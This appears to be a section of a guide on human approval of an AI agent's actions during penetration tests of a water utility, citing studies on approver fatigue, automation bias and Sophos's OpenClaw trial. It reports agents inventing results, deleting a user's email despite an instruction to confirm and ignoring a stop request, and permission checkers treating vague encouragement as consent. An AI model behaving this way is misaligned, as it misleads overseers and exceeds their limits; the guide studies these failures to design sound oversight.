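Findings need checking before anyone pays for repairs. In the 40-tester experiment by Yu and colleagues, reviewers rejected 25.5% of the 411 findings from testers with an agent and about 19% of the 139 from testers without one. One report written with AI described an account takeover, although nobody had reset the password or logged in. In a home experiment, Andrew Buchanan, a security architect at Lloyds Banking Group, saw an agent invent results when it could not complete a step. He then made it return the raw output of its tools with every conclusion, so that a person could compare the two.

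### When two signatures are worth their cost

Pedersen (2017), in *Two-Person Control*, reviews the practice of requiring two people to act together, which is common in bank vaults and missile silos. It stops a dishonest or careless person from acting alone, but fails if both people go along. In 2004, robbers in Belfast took relatives of two bank employees hostage. Both men had keys to the vault, and they let the robbers take £26.5 million.

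In a penetration test, the more likely failure is that both approvers make the same mistake. Suppose each approver misses a quarter of dangerous requests. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss the same request about 6% of the time. But if half of each approver's misses happen because nobody could see the danger from the request, that rises to about 14%. A second tester reading the same screen therefore adds little protection. A test leader who reads the command and an operator who checks the state of the plant are more likely to catch different mistakes.

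Requiring two people to approve an action is worth the delay when a mistake would be hard to reverse, the action can wait, and judging it takes two kinds of knowledge. Restarting the remote access server meets all three conditions, while creating a test account on an office computer does not. NIST's rule on dual authorization, reproduced in G5 Cybersecurity's *NIST SP 800-53*, suggests rotating the approvers to make collusion harder. It also tells organizations to consider the risk of requiring two approvals when public safety depends on an immediate response, which may be the case when someone needs to stop a test.

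### The load on the approver

If an agent proposes 2,000 actions during an eight-hour test and a person must approve them all, that person has about 14 seconds for each. If only 60 state-changing actions need approval, the person has 8 minutes for each.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, timed people as they approved or refused an agent's requests. The median decision took 33 seconds when the display explained the consequences. At that pace, reviewing 60 requests would take 33 minutes, and 2,000 would take more than 18 hours.

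Approval requests arrive unevenly. After breaking into a server, an agent might propose 20 actions in ten minutes, which leaves the reviewer 30 seconds for each. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls this overload "oversight saturation" and warns that it can exist long before anything visibly fails. The harness should queue the requests and show them one at a time while the agent continues with work that needs no approval.

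Reviewers' workload depends largely on which actions need approval. The Cloud Security Alliance wants a person to approve every ambiguous, high-risk or post-exploitation action. Post-exploitation covers whatever the agent does after its first break-in, which could be most of a long test. An owner can count the requests during runs on the replica and narrow the scope if there are too many.

### Do approvers notice dangerous actions?

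Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labeled as coming from an AI. They corrected fewer mistakes when doing so took extra effort. Refusing an agent's request should therefore take no more work than approving it.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports the largest experiment on approving an agent's commands. During a coding session, researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of the 1,053 paid testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic was promoting an automatic check that blocked 89% of the same commands, and the testers had little to lose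 because they were not working on their own projects. Even so, the drop over a session is a good reason to limit approval requests.

People did better in the study by Hossain and colleagues, in which 80 volunteers made 960 decisions. Judging requests was their only task, and half of the requests broke the user's rules. This probably explains much of the difference from Anthropic's result, and it favors a supervisor with no other work. The volunteers saw one of four displays:

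| What the approver saw | Forbidden requests approved | Permitted requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| The user's original limits and a full log as well | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence in one statement | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

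Most of the improvement came from adding information. The further gain from stating the consequence could be due to chance, with only 20 people per display.

Even with the best display, approvers let through about a quarter of the forbidden requests. If five of the utility's 60 requests were dangerous and an approver had an independent 24% chance of missing each one, the chance of approving at least one would be 1 − 0.76⁵, or about 75%. An owner therefore cannot rely on approval alone to prevent an action that would poison the water.

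Reviewers do not necessarily become more careful with experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of their reviews to 36.8% in the second, and comments per review fell by 22% from the first tenth to the last. The agents may have improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals but would not clearly justify the reduced scrutiny.

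People who are careful in one task may not be careful in another. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 software developers. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security incidents did this more often than those who did not, so a briefing on the dangers may not be enough.

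Approvers may also miss problems without realizing it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent. They readily noticed faults that made a check fail, but often missed silent ones while feeling highly confident. The PLC 2 hang in the earlier chlorine example was this kind of silent fault.

None of these studies tested plant operators during a penetration test. Operators have relevant training and more at stake, but they also have to run the plant while reviewing requests. A utility could test its own approvers with Anthropic's method, by having the harness occasionally show them dangerous requests that it will never carry out. If an approver approves one, someone else should take over.

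### What a request must show

Many approval requests show a command without its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever the file contains. An approver also needs to see the file, and the harness must refuse to run it if it has changed since the approver saw it.

Suppose a later grant lets the agent propose restarting the web program on the utility's readings server. A useful request would contain:

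| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Target | The readings server, 10.2.0.20, in the buffer network |
| Exact command | systemctl restart readings-web |
| Expected effect | The readings page is down for about 20 seconds, and the settings file that the agent changed at 1:40 p.m. takes effect |
| Worst case | The program does not start, or it sends a stored command to PLC 2 if the cable to the control network is connected |
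| Way back | An engineer at the server restores the settings file saved at 1:00 p.m. and restarts the program |
| Expiry | 2:10 p.m., or at once if the command or the plant's condition changes |

The mention of the settings file matters because a step that looks harmless can complete a harmful sequence. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor report.csv. The recipient is allowed and the file name is ordinary, but the agent built the file from the raw invoices. At the utility, a file of "test evidence" could contain engineers' passwords.

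The harness should fill in the target, command and history in the approval request from its own records, because the agent's description could be wrong or persuasive. Engineers should describe the worst case for each kind of action in advance.

### Silence and "go on"

An approval should count only if the right person gives it for that exact request before the request expires. The agent must treat silence as a refusal, because an operator who does not answer may be dealing with an emergency, such as a burst water main.

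General encouragement is also poor evidence of consent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a test of an automatic check on 52 real actions in which an agent went further than its user wanted. The check let 17% through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but counted something the user had said or approved earlier as permission. People can mislead an agent in the same way, as when a tester in the experiment by Yu and colleagues picked a forbidden network from a menu. A test leader who types "go on" after the agent logs in to the readings server has not approved a restart.

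Repeated approval should not turn into a standing rule. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn that a string of approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a settled preference. They also recommend distinguishing the refusal of one action from the refusal of a whole approach. An operator who refuses a server restart might mean "not during the afternoon peak" or "never restart this server". A single "no" button doesn't record which they meant, so the agent may look for another way to restart it.

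The harness has to enforce all of this. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

### Sophos's trial on its own network

The security company Sophos tried a light form of approval in 2026. Its red team gave OpenClaw, a general-purpose AI agent, a standard set of hacking tools and access to one of the company's older networks, as McKerchar describes in *We let OpenClaw loose on an internal network. Here’s what it found*. The network was live, but most of Sophos's critical systems ran elsewhere.

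The team spent most of its time on preparation. Strict controls on inbound and outbound traffic limited where the agent could send data it found. The team also turned its existing test procedures into written instructions for the agent, called skills, and used no outside skills. Sophos' *pentesting-skills* lists the published materials, which include a file setting out the agent's chain of command, its permission boundaries and what it must report.

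Sophos' *We Gave OpenClaw Red Team Tools (It Found Domain Admin)* (2026) reports a test that produced 23 findings across 11 attack paths. Mapping the system that manages the company's user accounts took three hours instead of the usual three days. When the agent could not get further without cracking a scrambled password, it proposed renting a powerful cloud computer, and did so after a person agreed. A rule that required approval only for actions that change the tested network would have missed this step, even though it could have sent a password to an outside service.

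McKerchar reports that the agent stayed within its limits. But this is a vendor's account of one test, on a network the team chose partly because it expected to find something. Sophos judged the quality of the findings itself and did not have people test the same network for comparison. The time saving applies to one phase and excludes preparation. McKerchar does not say how many requests the team received or refused, so the trial cannot show whether its approvers would have caught a dangerous one. The trial is reasonable evidence that an experienced team can combine approval with speed on an office network, but it provides no evidence about controllers.

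### Does approval make an agent too slow?

Critics can object that waiting for human approval wastes the speed that makes an agent useful. If each of 60 requests took two minutes to answer and the agent did nothing meanwhile, it would lose two hours of an eight-hour test. At two minutes each, 2,000 requests would add almost three days.

The usual response is to approve low-risk actions in advance. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a harness that always blocks some actions, always allows others and asks a person about the rest, depending on how much harm an action could do and whether anyone can undo it. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for scientific computing, similarly lets its agents edit files in the user's project freely but requires them to ask before writing elsewhere in the user's home directory, partly because such a change could alter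 their own permissions.

Rules set in advance help only if they settle whether an action is allowed. Yan had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated agent. Before starting, 35 of them set rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, and they chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the agent asked about actions outside its task, this group approved 67%, compared with 40% among people who had to approve every action. The people with rules may have felt already protected, but the study cannot establish the reason. At the utility, the manager should decide as much as possible in the grant, with a firm yes or no.

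An automatic check could handle some of the remaining requests, but its accuracy depends on how clearly someone has stated the limits. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) found that the checkers in three widely used coding agents approved 54% to 93% of out-of-scope actions when given only the user's original request. Anthropic, whose check did well on plainly dangerous commands, still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. A utility could use such a check to refuse requests before they reach a person, but not to approve them.

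The objection that approval slows testing is weak near control equipment. The utility loses nothing important if a test of the buffer network ends two hours later, and it can use the replica to measure how fast an attacker would move.

People may also give more thought to a plan than to a single command. Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it proposes and only 3% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic. Some of those rejections are surely matters of taste, but a plan lets the approver see where a series of steps is heading. The test leader and the operator should therefore agree on the route into the buffer network before the agent requests approval for any single step.

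### An approval table for the example utility

These rules apply only to targets and actions that the manager's signed grant already permits. Each approval covers one action and expires after ten minutes, except that permission to enter a network lasts until the end of that day's session.

| Action | Who must approve | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Start the test | The manager, after the chief operator has reviewed the plan | No test |
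| Scan the office network at the agreed speed; read permitted files | Nobody during the test; the grant covers it | The agent continues |
| Use an attack on an office computer that has already worked safely on the replica | Nobody during the test; the grant covers it | The agent continues |
| Use a new attack, create an account or change a setting on an office computer | The test leader | The agent skips it |
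| Send test data to any outside service | The test leader and the manager | The data stays |
| Enter the buffer network | The test leader and the operator on shift | The agent stays in the office network |
| Restart a program or server in the buffer network | The test leader and the operator on shift | No restart |
| Send one read request to a named PLC | The test leader and the operator on shift | No request |
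| Contact a machine outside the grant | The manager, in a new grant, with the consent of any other owner | No contact |
| Write to a live PLC, load a program into it or restart it | Nobody may approve this; use the spare | No action |
| Change the harness, the log or the agent's own permissions | Nobody may approve this during a test | No action |
| Stop the test | Anyone, without approval | The automatic cutoff still applies |
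| Accept a finding | The test leader, from the raw evidence; the manager then decides on repairs | The finding stays unconfirmed |
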